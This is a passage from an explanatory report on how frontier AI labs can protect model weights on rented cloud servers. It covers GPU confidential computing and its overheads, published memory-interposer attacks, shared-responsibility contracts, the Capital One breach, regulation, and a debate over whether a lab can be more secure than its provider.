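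Intel and AMD can often repair such flaws with an update, which the provider has to install. The lab is better off than with hypervisor bugs because the attestation shows the machine's firmware version, and the lab's key server can withhold weights from any machine without the update. A tenant on an ordinary server had no comparable way to avoid unpatched hosts during the Januscape repairs.

### What outsiders could check in NVIDIA's design

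Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the H100, from the first generation of NVIDIA GPUs with a confidential mode. NVIDIA has published source code for some of its drivers, but not for the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA, its software for running calculations on the GPU. The researchers modified the published code to record what passed between a confidential virtual machine and a single GPU.

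Researchers confirmed that in confidential mode the GPU hides nearly all its controls from the rest of the server. They tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the memory area through which a server normally manages the GPU. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a value, but in confidential mode only 1,042 did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA doesn't document what those 1,042 positions contain, so the researchers couldn't tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

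The researchers also found six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the GPU and the driver encrypt the contents but leave the labels around them readable. A hostile administrator could use these to follow the driver's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. On the route for erasing the GPU's memory, an administrator could tamper with the signal that the work is finished. None of these problems exposed a model's weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

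But CUDA handles the route that carries weights and training data, and Gu and colleagues couldn't see inside it. They saw CUDA request encryption keys and reasoned that it must encrypt large transfers, but they describe this as speculation. Outsiders therefore couldn't verify the part of the design that matters most to an AI lab. Unless NVIDIA shows a lab the code, the lab has to trust NVIDIA that the encryption works, though this isn't evidence that it fails.

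The weights are also unencrypted in the GPU's memory, because the GPU needs them in that form to calculate. The GPU protects them by blocking access to that memory. An attacker could get around this by opening the chip package and probing the memory inside, but NVIDIA's threat model, the list of attacks it intends to resist, excludes this. Gu and colleagues think such an attempt would very likely ruin the chip.

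### What confidential mode costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, at 99.8% of its normal speed on a B300, a GPU from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the processor and the GPU, because each transfer needs encryption and an extra step through shared memory.

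The delays are small but frequent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that each command to a B200, another Blackwell GPU, took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. The serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands each time it added one token, or piece of a word, to the answers it was writing, so this step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Engineers can avoid most of the delay by recording the commands in advance and sending them as one batch.

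Both studies used Intel processors with TDX and compared the same server with and without confidential mode:

| Task and settings | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests at once, 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers | 8 B200s | About 3% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | 4 B200s | 1.5% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |
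| The same, with 256-token answers | 8 B200s | 14% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving Qwen3-8B with unmodified software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 1 B200 | 34% to 39% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B with modified software, up to 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | 1 B200 | Under 1% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving Qwen3.6-27B with default settings, 128 requests at once | 1 B300 | 21% fewer | Yin and Wang |
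| The same, with one scheduling option switched off | 1 B300 | 9% fewer | Yin and Wang |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same, with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |

The largest performance losses in serving come from software written for ordinary GPUs. This software saves time by copying one set of results out of the GPU while the GPU works on the next, but confidential mode forces it to wait for each copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting into a separate part of the program, which removed nearly all the loss on a single GPU. With several GPUs, some loss remains because the GPUs also encrypt the data they send each other.

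Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead of confidential mode as 10% to 13%, but this range leaves out their 8-bit result. That result may not be typical. Developers usually choose 8-bit numbers to save time, but in this test, training with them was slightly slower than with 16-bit numbers even without confidential mode.

These figures come from companies that benefit if confidential computing appears to slow computation only slightly. Yin and Wang work for Phala Network, which builds software for running programs in confidential virtual machines, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Most of Yin and Wang's figures also come from single runs. Still, both pairs published bad results along with good ones, and they agree on the cause of the slowdown. A frontier lab writes much of its own serving software and could probably reduce the loss to a few per cent. For a lab that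 serves its models on 500,000 GPUs, a 3% loss would be equivalent to losing 15,000 of them.

### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection if someone can reach the inside of a server. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. They work because Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without the encryption key and infer secrets from the pattern. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this design weakness as a main cause of two of the attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

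| Attack | Cost of equipment | Affected products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with the older DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap, October 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the current DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

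SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, and the price of WireTap comes from The Hacker News (2025). Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which made it easier to dismiss these attacks as feasible only for well-funded laboratories.

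TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for an AI lab, because it affects recent servers and undermines attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used it on a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trustworthy, and extracted the key that the Intel processor uses to certify its attestations. With that key, they could sign an attestation presenting any computer as a genuine confidential machine.

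The researchers defeated the protection on NVIDIA's GPU without breaking the GPU itself. Software inside the confidential virtual machine normally checks that the GPU's attestation report comes from the GPU attached to that machine. Once the researchers could fake the confidential virtual machine, they presented a report from a GPU in a different computer and passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running their jobs with no protection.

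In the loading example, the lab's key server would accept the forged reports and send the decryption key to an ordinary machine, whose operator could copy the weights. If the lab accepts reports from every genuine Intel processor, the operator could forge them with a key taken from any suitable Intel server, without opening the one the lab rents.

Processor makers can't fix this with an update. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that new microcode can't change how its current processors encrypt memory, and SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM either. New processors could encrypt the same data differently each time. Intel's consumer version of SGX did this, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* therefore calls it unrealistic to wait for better hardware in 2026.

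The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside research. This is weak reassurance, because few people would be able to detect its use. KU Leuven says that another attack, Battering RAM, leaves no trace.

### Physical attacks by the owner of the building

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the company's products aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix, as does *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, the company's reply to the group behind Battering RAM.

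This position is reasonable for a company that keeps its servers in its own locked building, where a stranger would have to get past guards to reach them, and for a tenant worried only about internet hackers or other tenants. But a lab that wants protection from its provider is worried about the company that controls physical access to the servers. Intel also urged its customers to protect their machines physically, which a tenant cannot do.

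KU Leuven says Battering RAM attacks could come through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance. Someone could install an interposer during a repair that looks routine, perhaps on the orders of the provider's managers or a government. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", although confidential computing was meant to remove that need.

NVIDIA's threat model is broader in one respect, because it includes attackers who watch the connection between the processor and the GPU or remove the GPU from the server. But NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the processor to protect the virtual machine, so it fails if Intel's or AMD's protection does. Researchers who build on these products often accept the same gap. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large AI models on TDX and H100 GPUs, excludes both interposers and swapped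 GPUs from its threat model.

A chip maker may still fix a weakness that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the security processor inside AMD's chips. AMD said that this attack also fell outside its threat model, but released fixes in December 2025. It could fix the weakness because it was in firmware and not in the memory encryption.

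Labs can still make forged attestations harder to use. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check that a machine is in a secure location, or accept only processors on a list. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related approach in which an organisation endorses machines. If the list is short, a thief would need the key of a listed processor, so an outsider couldn't use the key from a server they had bought. But if the provider draws up the list, the lab must again trust the provider about who has had access to the machines.

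A lab that leases its own chips, as Anthropic does under Anthropic Direct, might be able to record each processor's identity before it enters the building. It could also post its own guards and seal the servers. These measures would make it harder for a technician to fit an interposer unnoticed, but a lab that takes enough of them is relying on physical security instead of confidential computing.

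Confidential computing protects a lab against many insiders, even on an unlisted machine. An administrator working remotely could read a confidential virtual machine's memory only with an unpatched software flaw, a stolen attestation key or an accomplice inside the data centre. Needing one of these is a serious obstacle for an employee acting alone, but a much smaller one for the provider's management or a state.

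### Training runs and other makers' chips

Both performance studies tested only a single server, but a frontier training run uses thousands. GPUs in different servers normally send data straight to the network without passing it through the server's processor. Confidential mode blocks this on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested, so the data has to pass through the processor at each end. In Yin and Wang's test, the encrypted path out of a GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second, compared with about 55 for the ordinary path.

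A large training run exchanges data like this at every step. Confidential training across many servers would therefore probably have a higher overhead than the 13% measured on one server, but neither study tested this. A newer standard, TDISP, would let a GPU or network card exchange data directly with the confidential virtual machine, and Asad and Grunseid expect it to remove the detour. The hardware and drivers they used didn't support it yet.

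Attestation also doesn't fully cover the connections between GPUs. On the B300 system, the provider's software sets up the switches that link the GPUs and decides which GPUs are grouped together for each customer. Yin and Wang found that a tenant could check its GPUs and see that the connections were working, but couldn't verify the setup software or the routes it had chosen. The GPUs encrypt the data they send through the switches, so a wrong route shouldn't reveal the weights by itself, but the lab still depends on the provider for setup that attestation should ideally cover.

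The protected area is also limited in size, and the largest available is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). Confidential computing doesn't encrypt the network traffic between racks, so the lab's own software has to encrypt it, which slows the system further. One unprotected server that holds part of the model is enough to break the protection.

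A more basic problem for a lab that uses several kinds of chips, as Anthropic does, is that NVIDIA's confidential mode protects only the copies of a model on NVIDIA's GPUs. Google and Amazon also rent out their own chips, TPUs and Trainium respectively. If either company signs an attestation for its own chips, the lab is trusting its provider to report on itself. That could still help against a single dishonest technician, because another team would control the signing keys, but not against a decision by the company's management.

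### Scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM, developed by Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a software defense that needs no special hardware, so it works on any server. AI software normally stores a model's weights in long unbroken stretches of GPU memory, in the order the model uses them, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out where each part begins and put the model back together. CloakLM instead stores the parts in random order and scatters them across the memory. It also fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

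The researchers tested the defence on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In the two models measured on a single GPU, it reduced the share of memory stored in unbroken order from more than 90% to less than 3%. The researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an undefended model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time when the defence was on. Each reshuffle took between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and reshuffling the memory once every 1,000 steps had no measurable effect on the speed of answers.

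The eight-hour limit makes the defence look stronger than it is. CloakLM doesn't encrypt the weights, and Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A thief gets all the weights in the wrong order and can spend months trying to reorder them, perhaps with better tools. The test also used only one method of rebuilding, which tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. Neighbouring pieces of a weight matrix may have statistical similarities that would help a more patient attacker.

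CloakLM also does not protect against the provider's administrators. It assumes that the hypervisor and operating system are trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can look up where the software put each piece. It is designed to protect against attackers who copy the memory from outside, such as a technician with a device attached to the server or another tenant who reaches the GPU over a shared connection. A lab could combine CloakLM with confidential computing, which blocks administrators but leaves the weights readable inside the GPU.

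### What labs and clouds use

Confidential computing hardware is easy to rent. Unmitigated Risk's timeline records Microsoft, Google and Amazon all promoting confidential computing for AI in 2024. In May 2025, Google announced confidential machines with H100 GPUs for its cluster management service. But these offers don't show that frontier labs keep their model weights on such machines.

The best-known systems in use protect users' prompts. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Each is meant to let a company's AI process a user's data without letting the company's staff read it. The user's device checks an attestation before it sends anything. Google's system runs Gemini models on TPUs, so confidential AI doesn't require NVIDIA's GPUs. However, outside tenants that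 rent TPUs, such as Anthropic, don't necessarily get the same protection.

Prompts are easier to protect than weights. A prompt passes through one machine or a small group of machines for a few seconds, so only those machines have to be confidential. To protect weights, every machine that holds a copy has to be confidential, including those that train the model and store its checkpoints. A company could therefore truthfully promise that nobody can read its users' prompts while keeping the same model's weights on ordinary servers elsewhere.

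Labs have said publicly that they want this protection for weights. In May 2024 OpenAI called for AI chips that keep weights encrypted until they are loaded onto an authorised GPU. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for running models so that prompts and weights are readable only inside attested machines. Both documents described what labs should build, and neither showed that a lab's main models already ran this way.

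Jain and colleagues write that most deployed AI models run without confidential computing because it adds delays of roughly 10% to 20%. They cite no survey of providers or labs, so this is an informed opinion. Delays are a less convincing explanation for Blackwell GPUs, where careful tuning reduced the serving overhead to a few per cent. The difficulty of covering training runs and several makers' chips may be a better reason for a frontier lab not to use confidential computing. Labs also have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so one may already protect its weights this way on some of its rented servers without having said so.

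## The shared-responsibility model and what it leaves out

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each publish a shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between the provider and its customers. Most customers rely on their provider to perform certain duties properly and have no hardware that would protect them if it didn't.

### How the duties change with the service

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the customer handles security "in" the cloud and Amazon handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs virtual machines. A lab that rents a virtual machine from Amazon's EC2 service has to update the machine's operating system, secure its own programs and configure the firewall. If the lab stores files in S3, Amazon also runs the operating system and the storage software, and the lab decides who may open the files and how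 to encrypt them.

With finished software such as Google Workspace, the provider handles most of the security work, but Google Cloud leaves customers responsible for who has access and what data they store. Microsoft says that data, devices, accounts and access management remain the customer's job under every arrangement.

| Duty | Rented machine | Managed service | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
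| Building, hardware and hypervisor | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Shared | Provider |
| Data and access rules | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The providers define these categories differently. Google counts its file storage as rented infrastructure, for which it tells customers that "the bulk of the security responsibilities are yours". Amazon groups its S3 storage service with the services it mostly runs itself. A lab that keeps checkpoints in both clouds probably has similar duties in each, but it has to read the terms of each service to be sure.

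Microsoft has a separate version of the shared-responsibility model for AI, which places a model's weights in an "AI platform" layer. Microsoft secures that layer for customers who use its Copilot products. Microsoft says that a customer that builds its own model on rented Azure machines manages the model's security itself. Frontier labs that rent from Azure are therefore responsible for protecting their weights, while Microsoft is responsible for protecting the machines that hold them.

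The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has tried to remove overlaps like this. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) calls for exactly one accountable party for each component, because otherwise the companies involved blame each other after an incident. But the framework makes model developers responsible for secure training infrastructure and platform providers responsible for keeping intruders out of their infrastructure. When a lab rents its training machines, both responsibilities cover the same machines. The summary table marks every layer of rented infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The framework also notes that AWS had not published an AI version of its model by May 2026.

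### Three meanings of responsibility

A company can be responsible for security in the sense that it has a duty to act, that it is able to act, or that it bears the loss if nobody does. The published models mainly assign duties. For some of the risks in earlier sections, the three meanings point to different companies:

| Event | Who has the duty to act | Who is able to act | Who bears most of the loss |
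|---|---|---|---|
| A lab leaves a storage bucket open to the public | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| An attacker escapes from a virtual machine through a hypervisor flaw | The provider | The provider | The lab |
| An intruder copies a lab's access key from a hosting platform | The platform, then the lab once it knows | The platform, then the lab once it knows | The lab |

The shared-responsibility model works best for an open storage bucket, because the lab has the duty, the means and a strong reason to act. With a typical inherited risk, such as a hypervisor flaw, the provider has the duty and the means, but any stolen weights would belong to the lab, so the provider has less reason than the lab to spend money on prevention. The provider does risk its reputation and future contracts, which is a serious incentive for a large cloud company.

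There is still a good case for dividing the work this way. A customer that knows it must update its own operating system is less likely to assume the provider does it. Providers can also afford specialists that most customers can't. Microsoft argues that companies running their own data centres often leave security duties undone because they lack the resources. In 2025 Microsoft fixed the actor-token flaw worldwide in three days, which supports the point.

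Providers also argue that customers cause most breaches. Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches directly to misconfiguration, citing a Cloud Security Alliance report that puts misconfiguration third on a list of threats. That list ranks threats by how much they worry security experts, so it is poor evidence that misconfiguration causes most breaches. Customers may well cause most breaches, since they vastly outnumber providers. But a count of breaches doesn't measure how much a single provider failure can expose, and the flaw Mollema found could have given an attacker access to nearly every organisation's tenant in Entra ID.

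Google accepts that the shared-responsibility model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security ...". It prefers the term "shared fate", under which it also supplies safe default settings, tested templates and access to cyber insurance. It concedes that the provider's and customer's duties during an incident "aren't easily defined".

### The Capital One breach

In 2019 Paige Thompson stole records of about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which kept them on Amazon's cloud, AWS. She had worked for AWS as an engineer until 2016, so she was no longer an insider there (SiliconANGLE's *Former AWS employee convicted in 2019 Capital One hack*, 2022). She found her targets with a tool that scanned AWS accounts for configuration mistakes, and took data from more than 30 organisations (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and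 computer intrusions*).

The theft used EC2's metadata service. A program on a rented machine often needs credentials to open files elsewhere in the cloud. It can get temporary ones by sending a request to a fixed internal address, which only software on that machine can reach, as AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains.

Capital One had misconfigured a web firewall on one of its EC2 machines, so an outsider could use it to send requests, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Thompson made the firewall request credentials from the metadata service and return them to her. The credentials had the firewall's permissions, which included reading the bank's stored files.

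Encryption didn't help in the 2019 Capital One breach, because Amazon's storage automatically decrypts files for anyone with the right permissions. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit complained that "one key unlocks both sets of doors", as quoted in *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*.

Capital One had made at least two mistakes. It let its firewall relay such requests, and it gave the firewall access it didn't need to customers' records. The US bank regulator, the OCC, fined the bank $80 million, faulting it for moving to the cloud without an effective risk assessment and for being slow to correct the problems (OCC, 2020). The bank's own auditors had missed "numerous weaknesses" in how it managed its cloud systems, according to the Associated Press's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020).

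Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought Amazon shared the blame, and in a letter they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether it had broken the law by selling a service it knew was vulnerable to SSRF (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, they wrote that Google had required protection against such attacks since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017.

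Amazon called the senators' claim "baseless", according to Law Street Media. It argued that the intruder was already inside the bank's systems before the SSRF step and could have used other methods instead (PubKGroup).

In November 2019, about four months after the bank announced the theft, Amazon released a second version of the metadata service. It requires a program to request a token with one kind of message and then present it in another. An attacker who can only make a firewall relay simple requests usually can't do both. The new version also rejects token requests that carry the header proxies usually add, according to Datadog Security Labs. Amazon still called the old version "fully secure" in its announcement, quoted in inks' *Defense in depth against SSRF vulnerabilities with the EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019).

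If Thompson could run her own commands on the machine, Amazon was right that the SSRF step was replaceable. The new version would not have stopped her, because any program on the machine can complete both steps. If she could only relay requests through the firewall, the new version probably would have stopped her. Amazon's answer also doesn't explain why its two main competitors had added protection years earlier.

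Under the test for inherited risk, the theft counts as Capital One's own risk, because correct settings would have prevented it. But the platform's design made the damage much worse, and Capital One couldn't have switched to a safer version of the design because none existed yet.

Afterwards, Amazon left the upgrade to its customers, and many were slow to make it, according to Datadog Security Labs. Four years after the breach, Amazon announced that new machine types would support only the safer version by default, though customers could still turn the old one on (InfoQ, 2023). One change by the provider can prevent a mistake that thousands of customers would otherwise each have to avoid, even if they are formally responsible for it.

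The courts never decided how to divide the blame between the bank and Amazon. In September 2020 a federal judge let claims of negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment proceed, in part or in full, against both (Mealey's, 2020). The parties settled for $190 million before the judge ruled on whether the case should go to trial (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2022). Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, notes that the companies didn't disclose how much each paid.

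### Certificates, logs and unpublished flaws

Amazon describes physical security as a control that customers "fully inherit" and tells them to use its compliance documents to evaluate its work. The most common are a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm tests whether a provider's controls worked over a period, and an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how the company manages security. Both are useful evidence that a provider has basic procedures and follows them. But auditors test samples against a list of controls, and that list may not cover a serious weakness.

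In 2023, Microsoft's cloud was authorised for US government use while its services still accepted a seven-year-old signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that government security requirements didn't consistently include sound handling of keys and tokens. A provider could therefore pass its audits despite having the weakness that Storm-0558 exploited.

Customers also need logs to investigate a breach. After the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft switched on detailed logging for victims without a premium licence, but had no earlier logs of that kind to give them. The Commerce Department asked for the internal records Microsoft used in its own investigation but received only some of them, so it couldn't fully assess its losses. British investigators couldn't verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

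The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers stop charging extra for security logs, record all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and keep those records for at least six months. Microsoft had already promised in July 2023 to include more logs in its cheaper licences. By early 2024 it had given US federal agencies, at no extra charge, the log that exposed Storm-0558, and it had extended standard log retention from 90 to 180 days.

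Storage logs have improved less. Amazon records changes to an account's settings by default, but customers have to turn on and pay for the log of who read each file in S3. Google also leaves most data access logs off by default. A lab can easily afford these logs, and without them it might have no record of which account downloaded a checkpoint. But it can't buy a log that the provider doesn't produce, as with the actor tokens in Entra ID.

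Until recently, customers often didn't learn about flaws that a provider had fixed on its own. Security researchers and companies identify known flaws by public CVE numbers. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers didn't always assign these numbers when customers had nothing to install, which made it hard for customers to judge how often a provider's systems had serious flaws. The board recommended giving all of these flaws CVE numbers.

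In June 2024 Microsoft promised to publish CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud even if customers don't need to act, and Google made a similar promise that November. The CVE entry for the Entra ID flaw that Mollema found is one result. Both promises cover only flaws that the company rates as critical, and an entry can appear weeks after the repair, as that one did. A lab can now learn about more of its past exposure, but often too late to respond quickly.

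### What a provider owes after a theft

Amazon's standard contract limits its liability to what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months. Suppose a lab stores 50 terabytes of checkpoints at $23 per terabyte a month. It pays $13,800 a year and could recover at most that amount if Amazon's storage service leaked the weights, even if it had spent billions on training. Google's and Microsoft's standard terms also tie the limit to roughly a year's fees, and such contracts usually rule out claims for lost profits.

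Frontier labs negotiate their own contracts and rarely publish the liability terms. How much a lab could recover depends on how its contract defines the limit. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon $110 billion over about ten years, so a limit of one year's spending on all services would be around $11 billion. That might cover the lab's loss, but a limit based on storage fees alone would cover almost none of it.

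A liability limit in the contract between a lab and its host doesn't necessarily bind anyone else. The people whose data Thompson stole were Capital One's customers and had never agreed to Amazon's terms, and a court declined to dismiss some of their claims against Amazon. If stolen weights led to harm, the victims might try to sue both the lab and the host. They would have to prove that the host was careless and that this caused the harm, which would be difficult if nobody knew how the thief got in.

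The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes some unfair terms about data, such as those that exclude liability for gross negligence, unenforceable if one company imposed them on another. This probably won't help a frontier lab much, because terms that both sides negotiated don't count as imposed, and ordinary limits on liability remain common.

Insurance could cover some of the remaining loss. Google Cloud offers customers access to policies from Munich Re and Allianz through a programme it still describes as a preview. An insurer would struggle to put a price on stolen frontier weights, though, because there is no public record of such a theft.

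### Who supervises the providers

The United States no longer has a standing panel that investigates major breaches and publishes what it finds. The Cyber Safety Review Board was examining Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies when the government dismissed its members in January 2025, and it never finished that review. Outsiders have had to rely on the hacked companies' accounts and on security firms such as Wiz for information about the October 2026 breaches of AI platforms. The Board also depended on voluntary cooperation, but it pressed Microsoft until the company corrected its account of the stolen key.

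Federal agencies can generally use a cloud service only after it has passed a security review under a programme called FedRAMP. The Board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old approvals, hold special reviews of the most important services and require providers to supply logs for free. In 2025 FedRAMP began replacing much of its paperwork with automated checks, which should make approvals faster and keep the evidence more current. Whether approvals also become stricter depends on what the checks test.

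FedRAMP covers several of the systems that labs rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because government agencies use them too. A lab can benefit when the government demands improvements to those systems. But the programme reviews only services that companies want to sell to the government, so it wouldn't normally cover a data centre that a landlord runs for one lab.

Financial regulators in Europe go further, because many banks depend on the same few clouds. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), they can demand information from critical technology suppliers, inspect their premises and fine those that don't cooperate. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. DORA also requires banks' contracts for critical services to include rights to inspect and audit the supplier.

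The EU regulators' recommendations to suppliers aren't binding, although regulators can eventually make a bank stop using a supplier that ignores them. The recommendations are meant to keep banks running, so they may focus less on the theft of another customer's model weights. CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda weren't on the 2025 list. A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers cloud and data-centre companies whoever their customers are. It requires them to manage security risks and to warn the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours, but it doesn't give a lab the right to inspect its host.

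British regulators have had similar powers over critical suppliers to the financial sector since January 2025, but can use them only on companies the Treasury has named. A year later, it hadn't named any. In the United States, two members of Congress proposed in 2019 that regulators supervise Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds as essential to the financial system (Law Street Media), but this didn't happen.

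None of these schemes specifically covers companies that host frontier models. The nearest US effort is a set of minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls, due by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Google and SpaceX both host Anthropic, so the standards could apply to part of its rented computing if they cover hosting as well as model development. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialised GPU hosts aren't among the six, so the standards would affect them mainly if labs had to demand security commitments and inspection rights from their hosts, as banks must under DORA.

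## Whether a lab can be more secure than its provider

No regulator specifically supervises the companies that host frontier models. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who writes on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that a lab's own precautions can't fully make up for a careless host, because the lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky, who also works there, replied in the comments.

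### The upper-bound argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The lab's weights are on the provider's machines.
2. Some people at the provider can reach those machines.
3. Those people could extract the weights.

If all three are true, the total chance of theft can't be lower than the chance that those people steal the weights. A lab's precautions in its own offices reduce only the risk from other routes. If several hosts have copies, the total chance can't be lower than the chance of theft from the least secure host.

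A lab can be more secure than its provider is on average, because the relevant security is the protection of the machines that hold its weights. The hacking group Storm-0558 could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in 2023, but nobody has shown that the key it used also opened Azure's storage, so weights there may have been much safer than email at the same company. A lab can also negotiate better protection than ordinary customers get.

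To support the first premise, Habryka pointed out that customers could use Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and that Microsoft had just started offering it too. He inferred that copies of the weights were in many ordinary data centres. The best objection is that the host may have the weights only in a form it can't read. Confidential computing can stop many insiders from reading them, though cheap physical attacks have defeated it.

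A lab could also split the weights between two hosts, which is easy for a stored checkpoint. The lab generates a random string of bits as long as the checkpoint and stores it at one host. It then combines the string with the checkpoint bit by bit, using XOR, and stores the result at the other host. Each half alone is random noise, but combining them the same way restores the checkpoint. The only major drawback is that this takes twice the storage.

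A running model is much harder to split, because it needs usable weights. The lab could run the model's first layers at one host and the rest at another, but the hosts would have to exchange data for every token. If each exchange took 10 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take 10 seconds longer. A thief at one host would get an incomplete model, but might be able to train a replacement for the missing layers. Cryptographic methods can compute with split weights without joining them, but they are far too slow for frontier models.

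A commenter on Habryka's post disputed the second premise, arguing that standing next to a server doesn't give someone access to its data and citing Amazon's Nitro design, which has no administrator login. This is a good argument against the threat from a lone technician or administrator, but it is less convincing for senior executives, who could order a change to the design. NCC Group's review of Nitro also didn't cover the physical security of the data centres.

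Habryka was mainly worried about executives. With their support, he argued, a corporate espionage team could alter the access logs, or direct a new copy of Claude to a machine it had prepared so that it wouldn't need to find the right server among thousands. A lab that checked attestations might notice the prepared machine, unless the team could forge them.

The third premise depends on whether such a team could read the weights once it had the machine. Habryka thought this would be fairly easy, and cited Anthropic's published design for confidential inference, which requires protections that most data centres lacked. The design shows what Anthropic thought hosts should have, but it is weaker evidence about the machines Anthropic rents, because the company may have negotiated extra protections that it doesn't discuss.

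Detection and deterrence could also stop a team that is technically capable of the theft. The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that stealing a customer's weights would be a felony, and that the risk to Microsoft's market value would far exceed any gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions though they had less to gain.

He imagined a case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing weights makes Microsoft 10% more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. If "10% more likely" means ten percentage points, the expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3% of the company's value. The theft would break even if getting caught cost 30% of that value. Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third within days of the scandal, so on these numbers the theft would be a slightly bad bet, even without counting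 the risk of prison.

Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would, within a year, think trying to steal from a lab was worth the risk. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners. Neither had data. Deterrence probably makes such theft unlikely for now, but it depends on the host's motives, which a lab can't control. It is also weaker if a government orders the theft and protects the people who carry it out.

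### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

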